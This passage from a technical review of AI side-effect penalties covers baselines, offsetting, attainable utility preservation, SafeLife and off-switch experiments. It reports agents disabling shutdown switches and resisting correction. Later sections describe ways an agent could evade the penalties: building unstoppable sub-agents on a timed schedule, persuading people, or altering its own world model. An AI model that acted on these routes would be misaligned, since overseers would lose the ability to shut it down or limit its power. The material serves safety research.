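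Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper, the agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the total penalty. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the vase would still be intact if the agent had never moved.

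Closing the door is also offsetting, since it undoes the agent's own earlier action. Whether people want offsetting therefore depends on the task. They want the agent to close the door because nobody asked for it to be open, but they don't want the agent to undo its work when they asked for an intact vase. Flo, summarising a July 2020 post by Krakovna for the Alignment Newsletter, describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding bad offsetting.

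Krakovna prefers to use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. The designer rewards the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue, so an agent that breaks the vase again stops receiving the reward. If this isn't possible and task rewards are rare, the designer can restart the inaction baseline each time the agent receives one.

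Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to rewarding finished states. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore the harm some of those states do. Many tasks have no distinct finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a new reason to resist shutdown. The third objection matters most here, because a fix for interference would bring back the concern about power-seeking. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo. They can describe how to do this for tasks with a definite goal state, but not for tasks in general.

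### Rewarding only what would have been possible anyway

The 2020 paper applies the inaction baseline to the reward for future tasks. Suppose the agent has been acting for $T$ steps. A simulated reference agent has followed the default policy for the same number of steps, from the same starting state. The method then draws a future task at random and sends both towards its goal by the best route. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs $m$, the value of the task is

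$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\,m)}\right]$$

In a deterministic world, this is the lower of the two agents' values. The reference agent never reaches a goal that needs the uneaten sushi, because by default the person eats it. Such goals therefore add nothing to the agent's reward, whether or not it has taken the dish. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

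In a deterministic environment, no policy has a higher $W$ from the initial state than the default policy (Proposition 2 of the paper). At every step, goal $i$ contributes γ to the power of the larger of the two distances, which can't exceed γ to the power of the reference agent's distance. An agent that follows the default is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it receives this maximum on every goal at every step.

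The two-state example shows the difference. The table gives the total auxiliary reward for all steps after the first, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both tasks equally likely.

| Auxiliary reward | Let the person eat | Hold on to the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks, no default | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Future tasks, with default | 0.45 | 0.405 |

With the default in place, holding on to the dish reduces the agent's reward by a tenth. In general the reduction is a fraction 1 − γ, which is close to zero for a very patient agent. The proposition rules out a reason to interfere, but it doesn't guarantee a strong reason not to. If holding on to the dish helped with the task even slightly, this term alone would not stop a patient agent from holding on to it.

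The proposition also applies only to the initial state. An agent that has already departed from the default to do its task may still gain by returning to it, which is how offsetting arises. Such an agent can satisfy Proposition 2 and still put the vase back on the belt.

### The gridworld tests of 2019 and 2020

Researchers have tested these incentives directly in a few small gridworlds. In the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with *Q-learning*, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. They combined the three baselines with several measures of deviation and ran 20 random seeds for each combination. They used a perfect model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

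In Sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both routes to the goal take the same number of steps in this version, so it had no reason to prefer either and sometimes moved the dish by chance. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. The researchers chose the weight β that performed best for each combination, and they included the hidden safety score when measuring performance. The successes are therefore a best case, but the failures are more convincing because no weight they tried prevented interference.

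In the environment with the vase on the belt, every penalty with the stepwise baseline behaved well. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent put the vase back on the belt. The undiscounted, loss-only version avoided this because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting there is no loss of reachability to offset.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2019. In their interference test, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent can block it while heading to a goal. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. In their offsetting test, only the two agents with an inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt.

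The 2020 experiment tested the future-task reward with and without a default. In the smaller worlds, the agents trained for 50,000 episodes, and the researchers counted unwanted acts over the last 1,000, when the agents had stopped exploring. The exact agents computed the reward from a table, and the learned agents estimated it with a small neural network that predicts how soon one state can be reached from another. In this version of Sushi, taking the dish requires a longer route to the goal. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path, and in Box, the agent may push a box into a corner.

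| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interferences per episode | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return to starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, no default, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no default, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Future tasks, with default, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The exact agents all learned the optimal policy for their reward, so the 1 and the 0 in Sushi reflect what each reward favours rather than chance. Without a default, the agent took the longer route to remove the dish in every episode. The learned agent interfered less often only because its estimates were imprecise. The agents were no less careful with the default in Vase and Box, but only the agent changes anything in those worlds, so the default had little to filter out.

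The *reversibility reward*, which the agent gets for being able to return to the starting state, also produced no interference in Sushi, although the two-state example suggests that it would. This is because the starting state in Sushi becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the reward is always 0 and can't favour one action over another. It would therefore fail to protect anything else in the restaurant too. The equivalent penalty in the 2019 tests was always at its maximum of 1 for the same reason, and *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of that work, likens it to a penalty for moving. If the agent could preserve the starting state by stopping somebody, as in the two-state example, the reversibility reward would give it a reason to do so.

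### When the default depends on chance

Proposition 2 covers only deterministic worlds. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty that randomness creates with the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. An agent should not interfere when the person would knock over the vase, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. It should therefore compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions.

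The formula above doesn't do this, because it treats the agent's outcome and the reference agent's outcome as independent. Suppose the future task is to put flowers in the vase, and ignore discounting. The reference agent finds the vase intact with probability 0.9. If the real agent does nothing, it has the same chance, but the two outcomes are separate draws, so both agents succeed with probability 0.81. If the real agent keeps the person away from the vase, its own chance rises to 1 and the joint probability to 0.9. The agent therefore still gains by interfering, even with the default in place.

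If both agents shared the same draw, the joint probability would be 0.9 either way and the incentive would disappear. In a simulator, a designer can arrange this by using the same random seed for both. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, since the agent would have to know what this particular person would have done if the agent had acted differently. This is a serious problem for a robot that lives with people, who are hard to predict and are the main source of irreversible events the robot didn't cause.

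### When doing nothing is harmful

All of these repairs depend on a default, usually "do nothing." That suits a cleaning robot, but Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the cup holder, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it now, or for doing any other damage that a crash would have done.

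Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point to a worse problem with the stepwise baseline. If the agent is driving a car, the least disruptive action may be to let go of the wheel. How serious this is depends on the type of penalty. A change penalty penalizes the agent for steering round a bend, because steering preserves many options that would otherwise disappear. A loss-only penalty penalizes neither steering nor crashing, so only the task reward keeps the car on the road. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving.

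Likewise, if nobody else is there to turn off the lit stove under the pan, the default is a kitchen fire. With an inaction baseline, a robot gets no credit for preventing the fire, and after the fire would have started, it is not penalized for breaking plates that the fire would have destroyed.

Krakovna and colleagues accept that defaults can have bad outcomes. They intend the default policy to represent what happens without the agent, not what ought to happen, so a fire that the agent didn't cause is not one of its side effects. This definition is reasonable, but it changes the safety property. A recoverability property requires the world to stay recoverable. A property with a default requires only that the agent leave the world no less recoverable than it would otherwise have been, so a verifier could approve a robot that does nothing about a kitchen fire it didn't cause.

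The pallet test has a similar ambiguity. Turner and colleagues treat blocking the pallet as interference, reasoning that an agent shouldn't impede workers. But the same grid could represent a pallet about to run somebody over, which a person watching would want the agent to block. The agent can't distinguish these cases from the positions of the pallet and the person. It would need to know what the person wants, and option preservation was appealing because nobody would have to specify that.

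A designer could choose a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues consider writing a safe policy by hand from expert knowledge, but this takes time, isn't always feasible and remains an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. If the default is that the robot keeps driving, a loss-only penalty would also discourage it from letting a passenger drive, because that leaves the robot with fewer options than the default does.

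### Larger and later tests

Sushi has only one belt and one diner. *SafeLife*, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in December 2019, is much larger, with benchmark levels on a grid of 26 by 26 squares. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns. Some levels contain *spawners*, which randomly create living cells and so keep changing the world without any action by the agent.

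Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels with spawners, the penalty grew whatever the agent did and outweighed the task reward. It also gave the agents an incentive to undo natural changes to the starting state. In an otherwise empty region, they would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns, so the penalty made the agents *less* safe towards those patterns. The same failure occurs in Sushi, where the agent interferes with a diner instead of a natural process.

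Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They compared each action with doing nothing, and used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. In the task with spawners, their agent earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty, and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. An agent penalised for changes from the starting state usually earned no reward in that task and wandered about erratically. But it caused fewer side effects than their agent in two tasks without spawners, as one would expect where nothing changes by itself.

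These results are good evidence that a stepwise comparison can work in a large, random world, but weaker evidence about interference. The side-effect score covers only the green cells, which were there at the start, not the yellow ones that spawners create. An agent could have destroyed every spawner without worsening that score. Turner and colleagues also evaluated their agents on the training environments.

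Comparing outcomes with inaction becomes harder in environments that are more sensitive to small disturbances. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a future very different from the one in which the agent did nothing. A strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one allows real harm along with incidental changes. In SafeLife, where agents disturb nearby patterns just by approaching them, Turner and colleagues found that their agent stopped moving when they weighted the penalty heavily enough. One proposed remedy is to compare the *probabilities* of outcomes with and without the agent, so that changes nobody would notice cancel out. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects in a similar way, comparing samples of 1,000 states from each case, but only for testing. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that used the idea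 in training.

Recent proposals still use a default action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the structure of attainable utility preservation, including a designated baseline action, and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the system runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This addresses the choice of weight, but somebody still has to choose the baseline action, and a wrong choice would have the same effects as on the winding road.

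Researchers have also tried side-effect penalties on language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents receive requests for favours, some of which would harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced harm in these cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The experimenters could define the harm in advance, so they didn't need to compare the result with a world in which the agent had done nothing. The agents also had no chance to stop someone else from doing something irreversible. The direct tests of that are still the sushi and pallet experiments from 2019 and 2020, both in small grids.

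## Shutdown, and whether to penalise lost options or any change in options

In the off-switch world, the robot is shut down if it does nothing. A penalty that compares the robot's options with that default doesn't count the options it loses by being shut down, so the penalty gives it no reason to resist. But disabling the switch doesn't lose the robot any options either, so a penalty that covers only losses doesn't discourage the robot from disabling the switch when its task gives it a reason to. Turner and colleagues responded by penalising gains as well as losses. In most of the published tests, whether gains are penalised determines whether the agent accepts shutdown, but penalising them also makes the agent less useful and leaves loopholes that a capable agent could exploit.

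### One formula for both penalties

Krakovna and colleagues write the two kinds of penalty as special cases of one formula:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t)-V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state. The index $x$ runs over the things the agent should remain able to do, $V_x(s)$ is how well the agent could do $x$ starting from $s$, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function $f$ determines which changes are penalised. A loss-only penalty uses $f(z)=\max(z,0)$, and a change penalty uses $f(z)=|z|$.

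In relative reachability, each $x$ is a state, the weights are equal and add up to 1, and $f$ is the loss-only function. In attainable utility preservation, each $x$ is a goal and $f$ is the absolute value. The choice of $f$ doesn't depend on the choice between states and goals, so researchers can test all four combinations.

Turner and colleagues apply attainable utility preservation to each action, by changing the agent's reward to

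$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these totals, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the denominator expresses that change as a share of what the agent could achieve anyway, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward.

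The auxiliary goals can be random. In the 2019 experiments, each one gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agents normally used 30. Five were enough in the gridworld where the agent can wedge a box into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities rise and fall together across goals.

### What each penalty charges for the switch

The table gives the penalties for the robot's two moves from START, using undiscounted reachability of the five states.

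| Baseline | Penalty | Wait | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | loss-only or change | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Inaction | loss-only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | change | 0 | 3/5 |

With the starting-state baseline, a robot that waits loses four of the five states, and a robot that disables the switch loses only START. The penalty for lost options and the penalty for any change in options agree here because neither action adds a state. With the inaction baseline, waiting incurs no penalty because the robot would be in OFF anyway. Disabling the switch keeps OFF reachable and adds FREE, A and B, a gain of three states out of five.

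Suppose the robot can earn $w$ more from its task by staying on. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty itself favours disabling the switch, so the robot may do so even if $w$ is zero. With the inaction baseline and a loss-only penalty, it disables the switch for any positive $w$. With a change penalty of weight β, it disables the switch only if $w$ is larger than 3β/5, assuming that it pays once. (Discounting hardly alters this. With a reachability discount of 0.9, the loss-only penalty for disabling the switch is 0.02, because OFF is then one step further away.)

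With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot is penalised only once. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it is penalised 3/5 on every step that it stays on, which comes to 6β if γ = 0.9. It can end the penalty by going to OFF, so a robot that had disabled the switch to finish a job might turn itself off afterwards. Researchers try to prevent this kind of offsetting, but in this case it would be what the resident wanted.

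Turner and colleagues defend penalising any change in options by arguing that people must remain able to correct the agent. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown keeps its own abilities, so a loss-only penalty doesn't discourage hiding.

### The tests with an off-switch

Turner and colleagues tested this in Correction, their gridworld in which the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the off-switch by touching it. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square but can't get there in two steps, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and fails at its task. They compared a standard learner, relative reachability, full attainable utility preservation, and four variants that each change one feature of it. All the agents except the standard learner and the one-step variant planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

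| Agent | Baseline | What the penalty covers | Leaves the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | none | nothing | no |
| Full method | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | yes |
| Decrease-only | stepwise inaction | losses | no |
| One-step comparison | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | no |
| Starting-state | starting state | gains and losses | no |
| Inaction | inaction | gains and losses | yes |
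| Relative reachability | inaction | losses | no |

The two agents that accepted shutdown both compared themselves with inaction, looked far enough ahead and were penalised for gains. The decrease-only agent differs from the full method only in not penalising gains, so its failure is good evidence that this penalty matters. Turner and colleagues expect that an agent with a relative reachability penalty would also accept shutdown if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains.

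Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar gridworld with the inaction baseline and found the same difference. Agents with any of the three loss-only penalties they tried disabled the switch, while agents with the corresponding change penalties left it alone. An agent with a simpler penalty, based only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, also left it alone. That penalty would not protect the switch in the off-switch world, where a robot in FREE can still go to OFF and so can still reach the baseline state.

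With the starting-state baseline, all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left it alone because disabling the switch is irreversible, but waiting is irreversible too. A more likely explanation is that shutdown ends the episode. In the off-switch world, a robot in OFF receives a penalty of 4/5 on every step. If the episode ended at shutdown, it would receive that penalty at most once, while a robot that had disabled the switch would receive a penalty of 1/5 on every later step and have a larger total after five steps. Ending the episode did not limit the penalty for Turner and colleagues' planning agent, because it simulated the future to the ninth step and counted the coming shutdown as a loss straight away. Turner and colleagues attribute its failure to delayed effects,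 but the comparison with the starting state seems enough to explain it.

So a penalty can appear to make an agent accept shutdown only because the penalties stop once the agent is off. A designer who relied on the starting-state result would get the opposite behaviour from a robot whose penalties continued after shutdown.

Krakovna and colleagues also note that their result for the inaction baseline doesn't carry over to the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck in a corridor until the episode ends. Another difference, probably as important, is that an agent that does nothing there never enters the corridor and so is never interrupted. Getting stuck is therefore a loss compared with doing nothing, and both penalties give the agent a reason to press the button that disables the interruption.

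A change penalty therefore protects shutdown only when shutdown is the default. If the resident finds the robot in FREE and tells it to turn itself off, obeying incurs a penalty of 3/5 under either rule, since the robot would otherwise have kept three more states within reach. Turner and colleagues intended something like this, because they wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down. That aim is sensible for a robot with a physical switch, but it is a poor fit for a system that people stop by giving it an instruction.

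### When shutdown is more than one step away

The one-step agent failed Correction even though it penalised gains. It failed because the value of doing nothing, $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues goal $i$ as well as it can, which may include disabling the switch on the next step.

Suppose the resident gives the robot one step's notice. The robot now begins in a sixth state, NOTICE, where waiting leads to START and disabling the switch leads to FREE. A one-step comparison compares FREE, from which the robot can reach four states, with START, from which it can reach five. The only difference is START itself, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1/6. If the robot waits until START, the comparison is between FREE and OFF, and the penalty is 3/6. The robot therefore has a good reason to disable the switch early, when waiting one more step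 would not yet shut it down.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay on and the reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.996, as in their experiments, avoiding shutdown is worth 250, while the one-step penalty for avoiding it is at most 1.

Inaction rollouts of several steps fix this. After two steps, the robot is in FREE in the future where it disabled the switch and in OFF in the future where it did nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch at NOTICE is 3/6. Nine steps were enough in Correction, where shutdown came after two. If the resident gave notice of ten steps or more, the robot would still be on in both futures at the end of a nine-step rollout, and the problem would return.

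Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by averaging over all later steps:

$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s$. If the default future reaches OFF after $N$ steps, the gain in each of FREE, A and B has weight γᴺ. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps' notice, that is about 0.005. The penalty for disabling the switch is then tiny, but so is the present value of whatever the robot would earn after the shutdown date, because the same factor reduces both. Long notice therefore doesn't tip the balance in favour of resistance as it does with a fixed horizon. The drawback is that their way of computing the average assumes a deterministic environment. Their off-switch gridworld didn't satisfy that assumption, so they have no results there for the stepwise baseline.

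### How the penalty limits changes in power

Turner supports the method with a lower bound, which says that an action can't change the agent's expected POWER by much without a large penalty. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that every state has the same average reward across the auxiliary goals. Then

$$\mathbb E_R\left|Q_R(s,a)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right|\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big|\,\mathbb E\left[\text{POWER}(s_a)\right]-\mathbb E\left[\text{POWER}(s_\varnothing)\right]\Big|$$

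where $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after doing nothing. The left side is the average penalty per goal before scaling. On the right, gains on some goals cancel losses on others before anyone takes the absolute value. On the left they don't cancel, so the left side can't be smaller.

For one-state goals in the off-switch world with γ = 0.9, disabling the switch changes POWER by 0.6 compared with waiting. This gives a lower bound of 4.86 on the penalty, and the actual penalty is 5.22. Stepping from FREE into room A changes POWER by only 0.04, which gives a bound of 0.32, but the actual penalty is 0.68. The penalty exceeds the bound in the second case because the move makes one goal easier and three harder. The penalty therefore partly discourages ordinary movement, which is why agents with a low γ in the 2019 experiments were reluctant to move at all.

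Scaling widens the gap between the two penalties, because a robot about to be switched off can achieve very little by doing nothing, which makes the denominator small. The scaled penalty is 2.61λ for disabling the switch and 0.10λ for stepping into room A, a ratio of about 26.

That gap matters for choosing λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If a job in room A is worth 1, the robot starts working when λ falls to about 10. The penalty for disabling the switch is then about 26, while staying on would be worth only 9 even if the robot could earn 1 on every later step. The designer would therefore find a useful λ well before reaching one at which the robot disables the switch.

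Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this line of work, doubt that the method is so dependable in general. It assumes a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a usable range between them. That range might be narrow, unstable or missing. People may also fail to notice that they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that they don't. The off-switch world makes the method look more dependable than it may be elsewhere, because the only useful job there takes a single reversible step and the only dangerous act is obvious.

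The scaling also sets an upper limit on λ. When the agent reaches its goal in one of the 2019 gridworlds, the episode ends and it can no longer earn reward on any auxiliary goal. The penalty is then exactly λ, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. The one-step agent in Correction left the switch alone only with λ above 1, which would also have kept it from completing any task that ended the episode.

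### Why not minimise power directly

A designer concerned about gains in power might prefer to penalise power itself. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, before either of the two penalties existed. They would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never plans to use the water there. Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes, looks like a natural quantity to minimise.

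*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives three reasons against simply penalising an agent's empowerment. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or not. Somebody who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximal empowerment, although its real influence may be small. And an agent penalised for empowerment has a reason to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

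In the vase example, an agent that maximises options protects the vase from everybody, while one that minimises them has the opposite fault and gets rid of it. In the off-switch world, a robot that minimised empowerment would wait at START and leave FREE for OFF at the first chance, since empowerment is 0 bits only in OFF. A change penalty creates no incentive to maximise or minimise options, because it compares each action with doing nothing. Breaking the vase is penalised because it changes what the agent could achieve on every goal that involves the vase, and doing nothing incurs no penalty.

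Later papers added technical objections. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2019 that empowerment depends inappropriately on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. In his dissertation, Turner instead objected that empowerment changes abruptly with the choice of horizon. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising only *reductions* in empowerment, and found that an agent could swap the sushi on the conveyor belt for a vase without penalty, because it would lose access to some states and gain access to as many others, leaving its total empowerment the same. Leike and colleagues proposed minimising only the irreversible, "destructive" part of empowerment, but left the details to future research.

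### What a change penalty discourages

Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising all differences in options can impede desirable change more than penalising only losses does. In a deterministic world, an action cannot make new states reachable, so without discounting, it can gain options compared with inaction only if inaction would have lost them. The extra penalty therefore applies only when the agent prevents a loss.

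A penalty on any change in options also applies to much of what people want from a robot. Turning off a lit stove when nobody else is at home is penalised for the same reason as steering a car round a bend, because both preserve options that would be lost if the robot did nothing. The penalty grows with the size of the disaster that the robot prevents. Disabling the off-switch also preserves options that would otherwise be lost, so the change penalty applies to it as well as to saving the kitchen, and a loss-only penalty applies to neither.

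A designer can avoid this only by telling the agent which losses people want it to prevent, for example through the task reward. If the robot gets a high enough reward for preventing fires, it will turn off the stove despite the penalty. But the designer then has to list the emergencies in advance, which a general rule about options was supposed to make unnecessary. Turner accepts a version of this limit. An agent under such a penalty could make paperclips, but people couldn't use it to stop someone else's dangerous AI system, because that would require a lot of power.

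### The largest experiment

When they released SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley judged that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before use in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues published results for attainable utility preservation in SafeLife about six months later. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, so the agent couldn't learn a separate value for each state.

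To produce the single auxiliary reward, a neural network compressed what the agent saw during 100,000 steps of random exploration into one number. The agent then spent 1 million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward from different situations, and 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty. Side effects are again disturbances of the green cells.

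| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with random spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The method reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by very different amounts, and the researchers had tuned its settings only on the first. Performance also depended on which randomly generated levels an agent trained on. Still, the results are evidence against one serious worry about the approach, that an agent in a rich environment would need an enormous number of auxiliary goals to detect the damage it was doing.

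Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for many different goals, so measuring almost any one of them will reveal the damage. Results with different numbers of goals complicate this. More auxiliary goals had led to fewer side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one, and they couldn't explain why. They also suspect that the penalty gave the agent an extra training signal that helped it learn its task faster, so some of the benefit may have little to do with preserving options.

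The penalty did leave the agent free to do things that it could undo. If the agent can get from one state to another and back, taking at most $k$ steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then its attainable utility on *any* single goal differs between the two states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and $k$ = 2, the limit is about 2, and the largest possible difference in any environment is about 33. In practice, the agent could push crates around with little penalty, whereas the agent with the starting-state penalty was more constrained.

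SafeLife provides very little evidence about shutdown, because it has no off-switch and its agents used the one-step comparison, without rollouts. That version disabled the switch in Correction, and the version that accepted shutdown there relied on a perfect model of a tiny world. Turner and colleagues list other limits too. Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, and effects far from the agent may not change its prospects on the auxiliary goals. An agent might therefore receive no penalty for wrecking something on the other side of the world.

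### Power that the penalty doesn't register

The lower bound on POWER holds for the auxiliary goals that the designer chose. A capable agent might still find ways to become much better at pursuing its own goal while its prospects on the auxiliary ones stay the same. Turner describes a case where the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. The agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour and, if it ever starts acting to survive for survival's sake, holds it to its original chance of surviving. The agent can then acquire as much power as it likes for its actual task without changing its attainable utility for staying on.

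Turner's proposed repair is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. The agent can't become better at its task without also becoming better at the goal that the penalty watches. He then dropped the penalty for losses, since an agent that passes up chances to do better at its own task is being modest. He also divided the gain by how much worse off the agent would be if it did nothing, so that the penalty wouldn't fade for an agent that was already very capable. The result is a gain-only penalty:

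$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb E\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right]-\mathbb E\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The new denominator causes a problem in the off-switch world. Suppose the robot's task is to be in room A, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. Disabling the switch raises its prospects by 9, and the denominator is 8.1. Stepping from FREE into A raises them by 1, and the denominator is 0.9. The penalty for resisting shutdown is therefore the same as the penalty for walking through a door, 1.11λ, although resisting shutdown is worth far more to the robot.

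Turner's own check in Correction gave a mixed result. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier one-step agent had done so for any λ up to 1. But at higher λ, the agent left the switch alone because the steps along its best route to the goal were penalised too heavily, so it gave up on the goal and had no reason to disable the switch.

Stuart Armstrong raised a more general objection about *sub-agents*, which are other systems that the agent builds or recruits. Both penalties measure only what the agent itself can do, so if it builds a second machine to pursue the same task, they don't count that machine's abilities. In the off-switch world, the robot could build a helper and then go to OFF without penalty, while the helper continued the task and had no switch that the resident knew about.

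According to Naiff and Goel, a sub-agent can get round a penalty that limits what an agent may gain, but not one that limits what it may lose, because the agent still has to keep its own options. For the sub-agent to work, it must be outside the agent's control when it starts to act, since otherwise its abilities are also the agent's, and the agent must be able to build it without a large penalty. They regard these as loose restrictions. Armstrong has described a schedule that would meet the second. If the sub-agent is finished on time, it holds the agent back for one turn before starting work, and if it is finished a turn late, it starts immediately. The agent's expected success is the same whether it builds or pauses, so the penalty for building is close to zero at every step.

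The objection applies most strongly to the feature of the change penalty that protects the off-switch. It does not defeat a loss-only penalty, but Naiff and Goel add that power gained through sub-agents still weakens such a penalty indirectly, because a sufficiently powerful agent has so many ways to act that it can do great damage while keeping its own options intact.

According to *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), sub-agents can be expected to cause less trouble because a penalty that preserves an agent's flexibility should lead it to build only sub-agents that it can easily stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and the future is uncertain. A helper that nobody could stop might use up the materials the agent needs for its other goals. This reasoning is plausible for an agent that will go on operating alongside its helpers, but less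 so for a robot that is about to be switched off. Even where it holds, the agent's ability to stop a helper doesn't guarantee that the resident can stop it too.

A designer could avoid the sub-agent problem by measuring the world instead of the agent. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise deviations from what they would otherwise have been. The penalty is then the same whichever machine causes a change. But somebody has to decide which features matter. If the penalty were based on displaced mass, a tiny nudge to the Earth that altered the planets' orbits over a billion years would be penalised more than the death of everyone alive.

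Besides building a machine, an agent could get round the penalty by persuading people to do what it wants, as Naiff and Goel point out. If the robot talked the resident out of pressing the switch, a long enough rollout should in principle show the gain in options, because the robot would be on in one simulated future and off in the other. The model would have to be good enough to predict how the resident will respond to an argument. If the robot instead persuaded the resident to finish the robot's work after it was switched off, its own options would be no greater than before, and it would receive no penalty.

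All these calculations also depend on the agent's own model of the world. Naiff and Goel worry that an agent could change this model so that its actions appeared to have little effect. They think it would have a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, since disabling the penalty would leave it free to pursue its goals in the real world.

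## What a guarantee of recovery requires when other people act

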